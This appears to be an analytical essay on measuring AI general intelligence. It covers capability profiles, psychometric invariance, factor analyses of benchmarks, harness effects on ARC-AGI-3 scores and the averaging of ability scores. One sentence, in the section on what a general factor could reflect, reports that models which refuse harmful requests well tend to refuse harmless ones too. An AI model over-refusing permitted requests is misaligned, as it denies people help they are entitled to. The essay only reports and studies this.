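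In June 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a profile of AI's abilities based on expert judgement. Seven of its nine AI Capability Indicators are for cognitive abilities: vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking) and knowledge (with learning and memory). The other two, manipulation and robotic intelligence, are physical. Each indicator has five levels, and the fifth is full human equivalence. To reach a level, AI has to accurately and consistently do what the level describes.

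Thirty-two experts, including AI researchers and psychologists, wrote the OECD's technical chapters and linked benchmark results to descriptions of human abilities. Another 25 reviewed their work. Relying on expert judgment lets the OECD rate abilities such as creativity, for which good tests are scarce. But readers have to trust the experts' interpretation of the benchmark results, and because the OECD did not test a sample of people, it has no percentiles to show how far a system is from a typical person.

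The 2025 edition placed current AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. These ratings describe the field as a whole. According to OECD's *From PISA to AI*, large language models reached level 3 on language, while the game-playing program AlphaZero was the best system on creativity, also at level 3. On problem solving, older programs that follow hand-written rules reached level 2 and language models only level 1. No single system had the whole profile, so treating it as one system's profile would make AI look more general than it was.

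The ratings are also old, since they cover systems released up to the end of 2024 and leave out the reasoning model o3, which the OECD intended to rate in the next edition. The Level 1 rating for problem solving is almost certainly out of date, given how well Astra does in mathematics. The OECD planned to update the scales in early 2026. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (OECD, 2026) has since mapped the indicators to occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes the resulting "AI Capability Gap Index", which compares what AI can do with what each job requires.

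### What a total would add

Matching AI to jobs is one of the best uses for a profile. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare a profile to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is enough to predict failure at three. Knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of past jumps predicts little unless one also knows how high the bars were.

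Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities. They used a language model to rate how much of each capability a benchmark question requires, from 0 to 5, and then estimated the level at which each system begins to fail. They also asked 410 employees in six fields which capabilities matter most in their work. They combined the two into a score for how well a system suits a task. A system can score well even if it lacks a capability the task requires, because the score gives more weight to important capabilities but sets no minimum for each one. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using it to choose what to pilot, not to decide what to automate.

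The results also suggest that a profile may be less useful for choosing between systems. Scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, and different kinds of work relied on a similar core of capabilities. If that holds widely, the best system overall will be the best choice for most jobs, and a total score would be enough to identify it. The profile would still help an employer decide which tasks to leave to people.

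*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several abilities, found something similar. Models with high overall ability also did well in most of its seven categories, and their profiles differed only slightly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each question counts towards only one category even if it requires several abilities, which would blur real differences between models.

Without a total, one system clearly outranks another only if it is better on all ten faculties. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each faculty, independently of the other faculties, one would outrank the other in only 1 pair in 512 (2 × (1/2)^10). Clear rankings would be much more common if good models tend to be good at everything, but then the profile would add less to the comparison.

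A profile also can't be used to decide whether a system is AGI unless someone adds a rule. Two people could agree on every percentile and still disagree about whether a system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 5th on learning is AGI, but they would know that they disagreed about how much learning matters. Publishing the ten results also lets readers combine them using whatever weights they like, which they couldn't do with only a total, since the individual results can't be recovered from it.

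## Whether human ability categories apply to machines

The AGI Score and DeepMind's cognitive profile both describe machines in terms that psychologists developed for people, such as working memory and attention. Anyone who reads a machine's score as the amount of such an ability it has relies on this argument:

1. In people, these tests measure distinct abilities.
2. A machine can take the same tests.
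3. Therefore, a machine and a person with equal scores have equal amounts of the ability.

The first premise has good support, despite the disputes about CHC theory, and the second is true of many tests, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of testing to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

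### When equal scores mean equal ability

The argument also requires measurement invariance, which means that equal scores indicate equal amounts of the construct in different groups of test takers. More exactly, two test takers with the same amount of the construct must be equally likely to get each score, whichever groups they belong to.

Suppose a person's score on a puzzle test is 20 points plus 10 for every unit of reasoning ability. A person who scores 60 then has 4 units. A language model that saw many similar puzzles in training might get 40 points plus 10 per unit, so if it scores 60, it has only 2 units. Another model might get 50 points plus 2 per unit, because its score depends mostly on something other than reasoning. If it scores 60, it has 5 units.

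Psychologists write this relationship as *X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *X* is the score, *ξ* is the ability and *ε* is random error. The intercept *α* is the expected score at zero ability, and the loading *λ* is the number of points each unit of ability adds. To check for invariance, researchers estimate *α* and *λ* in each group and test whether either differs between groups.

A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. The model that starts with 40 points meets it, so a 10-point gap between two such models reflects the same difference in ability as one between two people. That would be enough to track progress from one model to the next, but not to determine what percentage of people a model outperforms. DeepMind's percentiles and the human-based cut-offs in the AGI Score also need equal intercepts to describe abilities and not just scores.

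### Evidence from personality questionnaires

The best-documented failures of invariance come from personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* raised the problem in 2023, and Sühr and colleagues give a worked example. They gave GPT-4 the same questionnaire 100 times. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

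This example is weaker than it looks, because 100 runs of one model are not like 100 people. If GPT-4 had a stable personality, every run would share it, and only random variation would be left to analyse. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models on personality and attitudes to risk. They found that 81–90% of the variation between models came from a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question was, compared with 9–16% in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collects similar results from earlier studies. For example, models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and translating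 a question changed scores by 5–20%.

These results show that invariance can fail badly, but they do not apply directly to tests of ability. A questionnaire has no right answers, so a habit of choosing the first option can look like a personality. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, the same habit would produce a score close to chance, so it could hide an ability but would be unlikely to create the appearance of one.

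### How AI test scores group together

Invariance also requires the same tests to go together in humans and AI models. Several researchers have used factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, to look for groups of related tests in AI models' results. The earliest study was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author as DeepMind's cognitive framework. Ilić and Gignac (2024) then analyzed many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* followed in 2026.

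| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor: 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | Largest of five factors: 72% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | Single factor: 75% |
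| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | First component: 90% |

An exploratory analysis derives groups of tests from the data, while a confirmatory one checks a grouping the researchers chose in advance. Principal component analysis finds the weighted total that captures the most variation, so it tends to give higher percentages. Kearns's 72% is also a share of only the variation the tests have in common, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

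*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities: either every benchmark measures an unrelated ability, or they all measure the same one. The studies in the table rule out the first, since models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Their results differ on how close the second is to the truth.

Ilić and Gignac came closest to testing whether CHC's categories fit language models. They assigned their 12 tests to four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. This grouping failed because the analysis produced negative variances, which are impossible. A structure with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor combining reading with knowledge fitted better. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

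This is evidence against treating the four abilities as distinct in language models, but it is not strong. Reading and specialized knowledge are hard to separate in people too. They correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren. A separate reasoning factor was also unlikely to appear, because two of the three reasoning tests were mathematics problems and the third involved identifying the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that they had no tests of vision, short-term memory or speed.

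Burnell, Hao and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Their statistical model fitted poorly, which they expected with only 29 AI models. But models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability.

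Krakauer argues that a general factor peaked around 2023 and then weakened as developers introduced specialized reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The second figure comes from only four models, and the share stayed above 90% when Krakauer added models one at a time without dropping the older ones, so the evidence for a decline is at best suggestive.

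Krakauer also looked for specialization beneath the general factor. After removing the factor from five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark requires low ones on others. Five such remainders with equal variances have an average correlation of −1/4 for any set of models. The positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school word problems and coding (0.53) are more informative.

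None of these analyses can show how uneven a single system is, because factor analysis works on differences between test takers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and the test drops out of the analysis. Researchers could therefore find an almost perfect general factor among models that all lack one of the most important human abilities.

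### What a general factor could reflect

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models' test scores may have a general factor for a similar reason. Developers of larger models usually spend more on computing power and data, which tends to improve performance on most tests.

Models' test scores can share a single common factor even if the models have no general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* found one factor that explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models. The same result would appear if each model consisted of ten unconnected programs, one for each of ten tests, and all ten improved with the computing power used in training. If computing power accounted for 75% of the variation in every score, any two tests would have a correlation of 0.75, and factor analysis would find a single factor explaining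 75% of the variation. Real models are not built like this, but the statistic cannot rule out that they also lack a general ability. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), another factor analysis of benchmarks, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical "rather than cognitive".

Kearns argues that the general factor is illusory and mostly a stand-in for model size. In Kearns's data, size accounted for 47% of the variation in the largest factor, and controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then included size in an analysis that also rescaled the scores to correct for guessing and to stretch out differences near the top and bottom. This analysis produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

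That conclusion is too strong. A version that rescaled the scores but left out size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Controlling for size also left a substantial average correlation of 0.48 unexplained.

Other shared causes could explain some of it. Models train on overlapping internet text, and developers try to improve their results on the same well-known benchmarks. Later models also tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Many models on public leaderboards are also slight variations on one another. Ilić and Gignac discarded about 85% of their original 3,862 models for this and similar reasons, partly by checking how closely the models' names matched.

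Scores that rise together because of a common cause, such as more training, may still reflect a general ability. Training could give a model that ability, which then raises all its scores. Similarly, better nutrition makes children taller, but height is still a real property of each child. As with *g* in people, correlations alone cannot show whether a general ability exists.

The choice of tests matters too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained 77% of the variation, while a single factor explained only 47%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless ones. These benchmarks measure what models tend to do as well as what they are able to do, so they provide little evidence about general intelligence. But the results do show that testing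 a large number of models does not always produce a strong general factor.

### Tests that isolate an ability only in people

Test designers can rely on facts about people that are not true of machines. Repeating a list of digits is a reasonable test of a person's working memory because the person has to hold the digits in mind. A language model can refer back to any part of a short conversation, so the task is closer to copying. Counting the t's in "tennessee", one of the sample tasks in the AGI Score, is a simple reading test for someone who sees the letters. A model that receives the word as chunks of several characters has to know how each chunk is spelled, so it could miscount even if it can understand whole books.

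In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) say that working memory and processing speed, two of the ten abilities in the AGI Score, are not very insightful categories for AI. GPT-5's results support this view of working memory. It lost points in that category only on tasks with images or sound, which suggests that its main problem was perception. A developer who took the label literally might spend months trying to improve the model's memory instead of its perception.

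A model may have seen the test questions in training, a problem called contamination that is much less of a concern with people. Even a model that has not seen them may have learned patterns that work only for familiar wording. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems substantially altered models' results, whereas a child who can solve such a problem can still solve it when the name changes. *Defining Intelligence* argues that current ways of training and testing AI can be expected to produce "artificial achievement", or expertise, rather than intelligence.

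Sühr and colleagues also think many comparisons are too easy to pass. People's average scores on a five-point personality scale are usually near the middle, ranging from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample. Personality tests include reversed items, such as "is talkative" and "is quiet", so a model that gives the same answer to every question also ends up near the middle. Its average will look human even though it has not responded to the content. Ability tests have a related problem. Researchers often defend a new test of machine intelligence by showing that it correlates with older ones, but if the older tests mostly reflect computing power, the new one probably does too.

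Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are a good way to rank models, since rankings on well-known image tests stayed much the same when researchers rebuilt the tests with new pictures. But the scores changed, and the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A person and a language model have learned from very different things, so the one that does better on the current test may do worse on a new version.

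### Human abilities as a checklist

Defenders of the human categories can keep the list without the claim about equal abilities. Burnell and colleagues say that DeepMind's framework is about what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They think that some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack. On this view, a category such as memory is a reminder to test whether a system can do what people do with their memories.

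This is a good reply for many purposes. If a system forgets on Tuesday what a colleague told it on Monday, an employer will want to know, whatever the cause. Testing for this requires neither a theory of machine memory nor measurement invariance. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) adds that comparing AI with human norms may reveal where it is developing abilities in its own way, which would be hard to notice without a common list of abilities.

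However, the reply doesn't justify every use of the results. If a system scores at the 80th percentile for reasoning, readers will expect it to handle most new reasoning problems better than a typical adult, and a checklist alone doesn't justify that expectation. A checklist of human abilities may also miss weaknesses that people don't have, such as changing an answer when someone reorders the options.

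Burnell and colleagues expect a significant weakness in any faculty to lead to failures at real tasks. This expectation can be tested. If a system scored poorly on attention but coped with everything in ordinary life and work, that would be good evidence that attention does not belong on the list, or that the tests do not measure it.

### Scales designed for AI

Zhou and colleagues built their own scales instead of giving machines human tests. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of the test taker, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. One of these two rates how unusual the question is, which helps detect contamination. The other rates the amount of work involved, since ten easy additions are harder to get completely right than one but need no more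 mathematical ability.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.94. To estimate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale, plot the system's success rate against the level of demand, and find where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of its natural-science questions right, and its estimated ability was 4.3.

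This ability estimate is more stable than a percentage of correct answers. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest natural-science questions 500 times would reduce Llama's score from 62% to below 40%, but its estimated ability would remain 4.3. The estimate also depends only on the system's own answers, whereas the results of a factor analysis can change whenever researchers add new models. When human tests are given to machines, there is usually no evidence that the scores predict performance on new questions. Zhou and colleagues report that their ratings predict which new questions a system will answer correctly, and do so better than less interpretable methods when the questions come from unfamiliar tasks or benchmarks.

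The scales reflect some human assumptions. Zhou and colleagues adapted many of the categories from psychology, and the ratings depend on judgments about what is demanding, made by people or by a language model trained on their writing. The scales also overlap. Ratings for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with those on two other scales, though this may reflect the choice of questions.

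*Scales++* (2025) later used the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions. Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to AI at work, but had to drop two capabilities because raters could not agree on how much of each a question required. These were attention combined with inhibitory control (holding back an impulse) and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Attention is also one of DeepMind's ten faculties, and the raters' disagreement suggests that some human categories may be hard to apply consistently to AI tasks.

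*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) connects the scales to people again by tying each level to the share of the world's population who would succeed at a question at that level. Each step up divides that share by the same factor. This would make it easier to say what "human level" means on each scale, but it brings back the assumption that a question of a given difficulty demands the same ability from a person and a machine.

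### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would give many people and models the same questions and check whether the loadings and intercepts match. Models are harder to sample than people because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, nobody has defined the population of models. A public leaderboard may list 4,500 models, but many derive from a few originals. Testers would at least need to count closely related models as one and repeat the analysis with each new generation.

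A second kind of evidence is whether scores best predict other scores within the same category. If "mathematical reasoning" is a distinct ability in models, a model's score on one mathematics test should predict its score on a second mathematics test better than its history quiz score does, even among models of similar size and age. If all scores predicted one another equally well, that would support a general ability or a common cause, but not ten separate categories.

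Experiments could provide the strongest evidence, because researchers can change a model in ways they cannot change a person. They could take several copies of a model, train each on tests from a single category, and then measure all of them on new tests from every category. If training on three kinds of logic puzzle improved performance on a fourth kind but did not improve memory or social understanding, reasoning would be a real category for that model. If training improved performance only on the three kinds of puzzle it covered, reasoning would be only a name for a collection of separate skills. Holding computing power constant while varying the training data would also help separate a general ability from the effects of scale.

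The evidence so far supports using human categories to decide what to test, but not treating a machine's score as a measure of how much of a human ability it has. This may change sooner for some abilities than for others. Researchers first proposed in 1974 that human working memory was more than short-term storage, and it took decades of experiments to show that the two are connected but distinct.

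## Tools, memory aids and what counts as the system

Suppose a company uses a language model that retains nothing between sessions. On Monday, the model reads a meeting transcript and writes in a notes file that Priya will call the supplier. A week later, the software running the model loads the file into a new session, someone asks who was going to call the supplier, and the model answers correctly. It is not obvious whether this model has long-term memory.

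Under the principles of DeepMind's two schemes, a model that looks up a fact in a file counts as remembering it. Morris and colleagues define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, and Burnell and colleagues apply the same idea to memory. They note that "long-term memory" and "short-term memory" are names for mechanisms in the human brain that may not be relevant to AI, so they would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the model looked up a name in a file or stored it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

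Hendrycks and colleagues would probably disagree. They count rereading old information in a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as a "capability contortion", because it lets a strength hide a weakness. Internet search is another. They think it hides the model's inability to reliably retrieve what it learned in training and its lack of a lasting store of its own experiences. Their storage tests exclude external tools for this reason, but they give only internet search as an example, so a grader has to decide whether a notes file counts too.

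If graders allowed both notes and search, GPT-5's AGI Score could rise from 57% to as much as 71% with no change to the model. It could gain up to 10 points for storage and 4 for avoiding hallucinations.

### Whether workarounds should count

A ban on workarounds is consistent with the stated aims of Hendrycks and colleagues. They want to find out whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they worry that it could pass more general tasks by using "compensatory strategies".

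They would accept a separate module as long-term memory, and suggest a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, which could keep changing as the system gains experience. But an adapter is an addition to the original model, just as a file is. If one system records the meeting in an adapter, another records it in a file, and both answer every question about it equally well, they differ only in how they store the information. Defining AGI by capabilities gives no reason to award one system 10 points and the other zero.

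The best defence of the ban is that the two systems would not perform equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts are inefficient and computationally demanding, can overload a model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. For example, if each working day adds 50,000 words and the model processes its whole history once a day, by day 20 it will have processed 10.5 million words in total, although the history is only 1 million words long.

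A notes file is shorter and takes less computation to reread, but the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. If someone mentions a nut allergy during a meeting and the notes list only the decisions, the model may order a walnut cake for the next one. Written notes are also a poor way to store a voice, and one of the storage tests requires the system to hear several named speakers and recognize them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

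These are good reasons to expect a notes file to do worse than a real memory. But they are all predictions about performance, so testers could check them without banning notes. They could ask about passing remarks, include voices and faces, run the test for a month and record the cost. If a system with a notes file did well on all of this, it would be hard to say what ability it lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure how quickly the workarounds fail, and the best evidence comes from tasks much shorter than a month.

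### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. The player sees only a grid of coloured squares and learns by trying moves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) explains that the score measures how efficiently the player uses actions compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar pairs of scores for two later models.

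| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The difference in reasoning settings explains almost none of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. The finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels also comes from the adapter runs.

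With the standard harness, Astra is in much the same position as the model with the notes file, since it has its notes but not the thinking behind them. The results give Hendrycks and colleagues some support, because notes were a poor substitute for the full reasoning. But switching to a harness that kept more information was enough to close the gap, and it also cost less, at least over the length of a game. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness for about $19,000, and 54.8% with the standard harness at the same reasoning setting for about $41,000.

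*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows that well-organized notes can help agents a great deal. Frieder's agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files that remained available after the context window filled up. The system used an open model on a single graphics card and did not train any weights on the test games, but it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The run lasted only nine hours, so we can't tell from it whether the files would still work after several weeks.

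OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. It also argues that the new settings are a fairer test because ChatGPT uses them and OpenAI trains its models to work that way.

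In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, ARC Prize had explained why it chose a minimal setup. Engineers can raise a score by putting their own strategies for the games into a harness, so the score partly measures the engineers' intelligence. ARC Prize also thought that a future AGI would not need task-specific help. When OpenAI published its higher scores, ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

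The objection to task-specific help does not apply to the adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. It preserves a model's reasoning in the same way whether the model is playing a game or fixing a spreadsheet. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of what Astra can do as people normally use it. The standard score is more useful for comparing models, partly because the adapter scores are all so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish the models. That comparison is not entirely neutral, since a shared harness suits some models' training better than others'.

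ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores, which should prevent a mistake that spread in September. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The mistake is easy to repeat because the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* has only one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry (7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6) and no column for the harness.

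### The case for testing whole systems

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Even if testers could isolate the model, they would learn little from its results about a product that has instructions, tools and access to other AI systems.

They admit the awkward consequence that if a better harness makes a model more intelligent, then a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Most people would say that the person has the same mind and can now do more. A percentile for the whole system therefore measures what it can do but doesn't explain why. That is mostly enough for an employer, but a researcher deciding whether to improve a model's memory or its reasoning needs to know why, and has to test the same model with different harnesses to find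 out.

Testing the whole system also requires a rule about which parts belong to it, or developers could build a special harness for every test. Schema is a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, with no change to its weights. The method might help with many other problems, but a score on these games alone can't show that. A sensible rule would be to fix the harness before the tests begin and use it for the entire battery. Developers would then gain more from a general memory aid that helps on many tests than from a trick that helps only on the grid-game test.

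### Giving people the same tools

Burnell and colleagues ask that people and AI systems have equal access to tools. Otherwise, a system with a search engine could outrank people at remembering history only because the people had to rely on their own memories. But if everyone can search, the test measures searching instead of memory. Similarly, a multiplication test with calculators measures little more than careful typing. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers have to consider the problem separately for each test.

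ARC Prize faced this problem when it tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote programs, first to find routes and then to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

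Giving the human testers a code interpreter would not have made the comparison fair, since most people cannot program. Banning notes for both sides would also be unfair, because a person can remember the last few moves, while a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again from whatever record remains. Since the same rules can affect people and models so differently, researchers could test both with and without tools and publish all four results. If a system is ahead only when it has tools that the people lack, readers will see that the tools explain the lead.

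### Teams of agents and families of models

Several models working together already count as one system in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. In Frieder's entry for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. It is reasonable to call this one system because it receives a puzzle and returns its answers without a person deciding which agent to trust.

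Zeng and colleagues' highest score, 98.98% on the public games, is harder to classify. They first ran every game with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then reran any game that scored below 80 with another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and kept the higher score. The rule is automatic, but it requires scores, which people rarely have in ordinary work. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of solving any task, independently of each other. At least one of them will solve 84% of the tasks (1 − 0.4²), but someone who cannot tell which answer is right and picks one at random will be right only 60% of the time. A team should get credit for the better answer only if it can identify that answer itself.

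Models do not form one system merely because the same company owns them. When OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, many people were already arguing about whether Astra was AGI. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra formalized and verified it. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not good evidence that Astra could have found it. If OpenAI released a product in which Astra passed hard mathematics problems to the stronger model, the proof would be evidence about that product.

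A company could go further and put hundreds of narrow programs behind a single chat window, with another program to send each question to the right one. A battery that tests one skill at a time might rate this bundle as highly as a single versatile model. Tasks that combine skills would be a better test. For example, a tester could ask the bundle to read an X-ray, explain the result to a patient in Portuguese, and change the explanation when she mentions an old injury. The tester could also teach it a skill that none of the programs was built for. If the bundle could do all this, the number of programs inside it would not be a good reason to deny that it was general. As Burnell and colleagues note, the human brain also has many connected modules with different functions.

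## Weighting and averaging many scores into one

To turn ten scores into one, testers have to decide how much weight to give each ability and how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They face these decisions even if they already agree on which abilities to test and what counts as the system.

Suppose one system scores 90 for reasoning and 10 for memory, while another scores 50 for both. Both average 50, but whether they are equally useful depends on the tasks. Suppose also that each score is the percentage of the time that the ability works. If half of all tasks need only reasoning and the rest need only memory, both systems will succeed half the time. If every task needs both abilities, and the abilities fail independently, the uneven system will succeed 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and the even one 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

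### From the average to the minimum

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is just the lowest score. All of these are cases of the generalized mean:

*M*ₚ = (*w*₁*s*₁^*p* + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are weights that add up to 1, and the exponent *p* controls how much high scores can offset low ones. The lower *p* is, the more a low score pulls down the result.

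The table applies this to the pair of scores 90 and 10, and to Hendrycks and colleagues' published results for GPT-5. As percentages of the maximum for each ability, in the AGI Score's usual order, from knowledge to speed, those results are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30.

| Mean | *p* | Formula with equal weights | 90 and 10 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n* | 50 | 57 |
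| Generalized, exponent 0.5 | 0.5 | ((√*s*₁ + … + √*s*ₙ)/*n*)² | 40 | 49 |
| Geometric | approaches 0 | (*s*₁ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 30 | 0 |
| Harmonic | −1 | *n*/(1/*s*₁ + … + 1/*s*ₙ) | 18 | 0 |
| Minimum | approaches −∞ | the lowest *s* | 10 | 0 |

GPT-5's zeros all come from long-term memory storage. The geometric mean of its other nine scores is 58.

The weights also affect the overall score, though less. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57 to 66. Doubling the weights of the three memory abilities instead lowers it to 50. The 16-point difference is about half the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

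Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI. A system with full marks on every ability gets that score whatever weights and mean the testers use. These choices do affect claims about partial progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI.

### What equal weights do

Even with equal weights, scores that vary more have more influence on a total, as Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. If the leading models all score between 88 and 92 for knowledge but between 10 and 70 for memory, memory will almost entirely determine their ranking. Reynolds adds that putting two scores on the same scale doesn't make their units equal. Ten points for speed represent as much progress as ten for mathematics only if there is a reason to treat them as equal.

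Overlapping tests cause another problem. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a public leaderboard that averages six benchmarks for 4,576 models. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same thing twice. When Sha and Zhao chose weights at random, a different model came first 38% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

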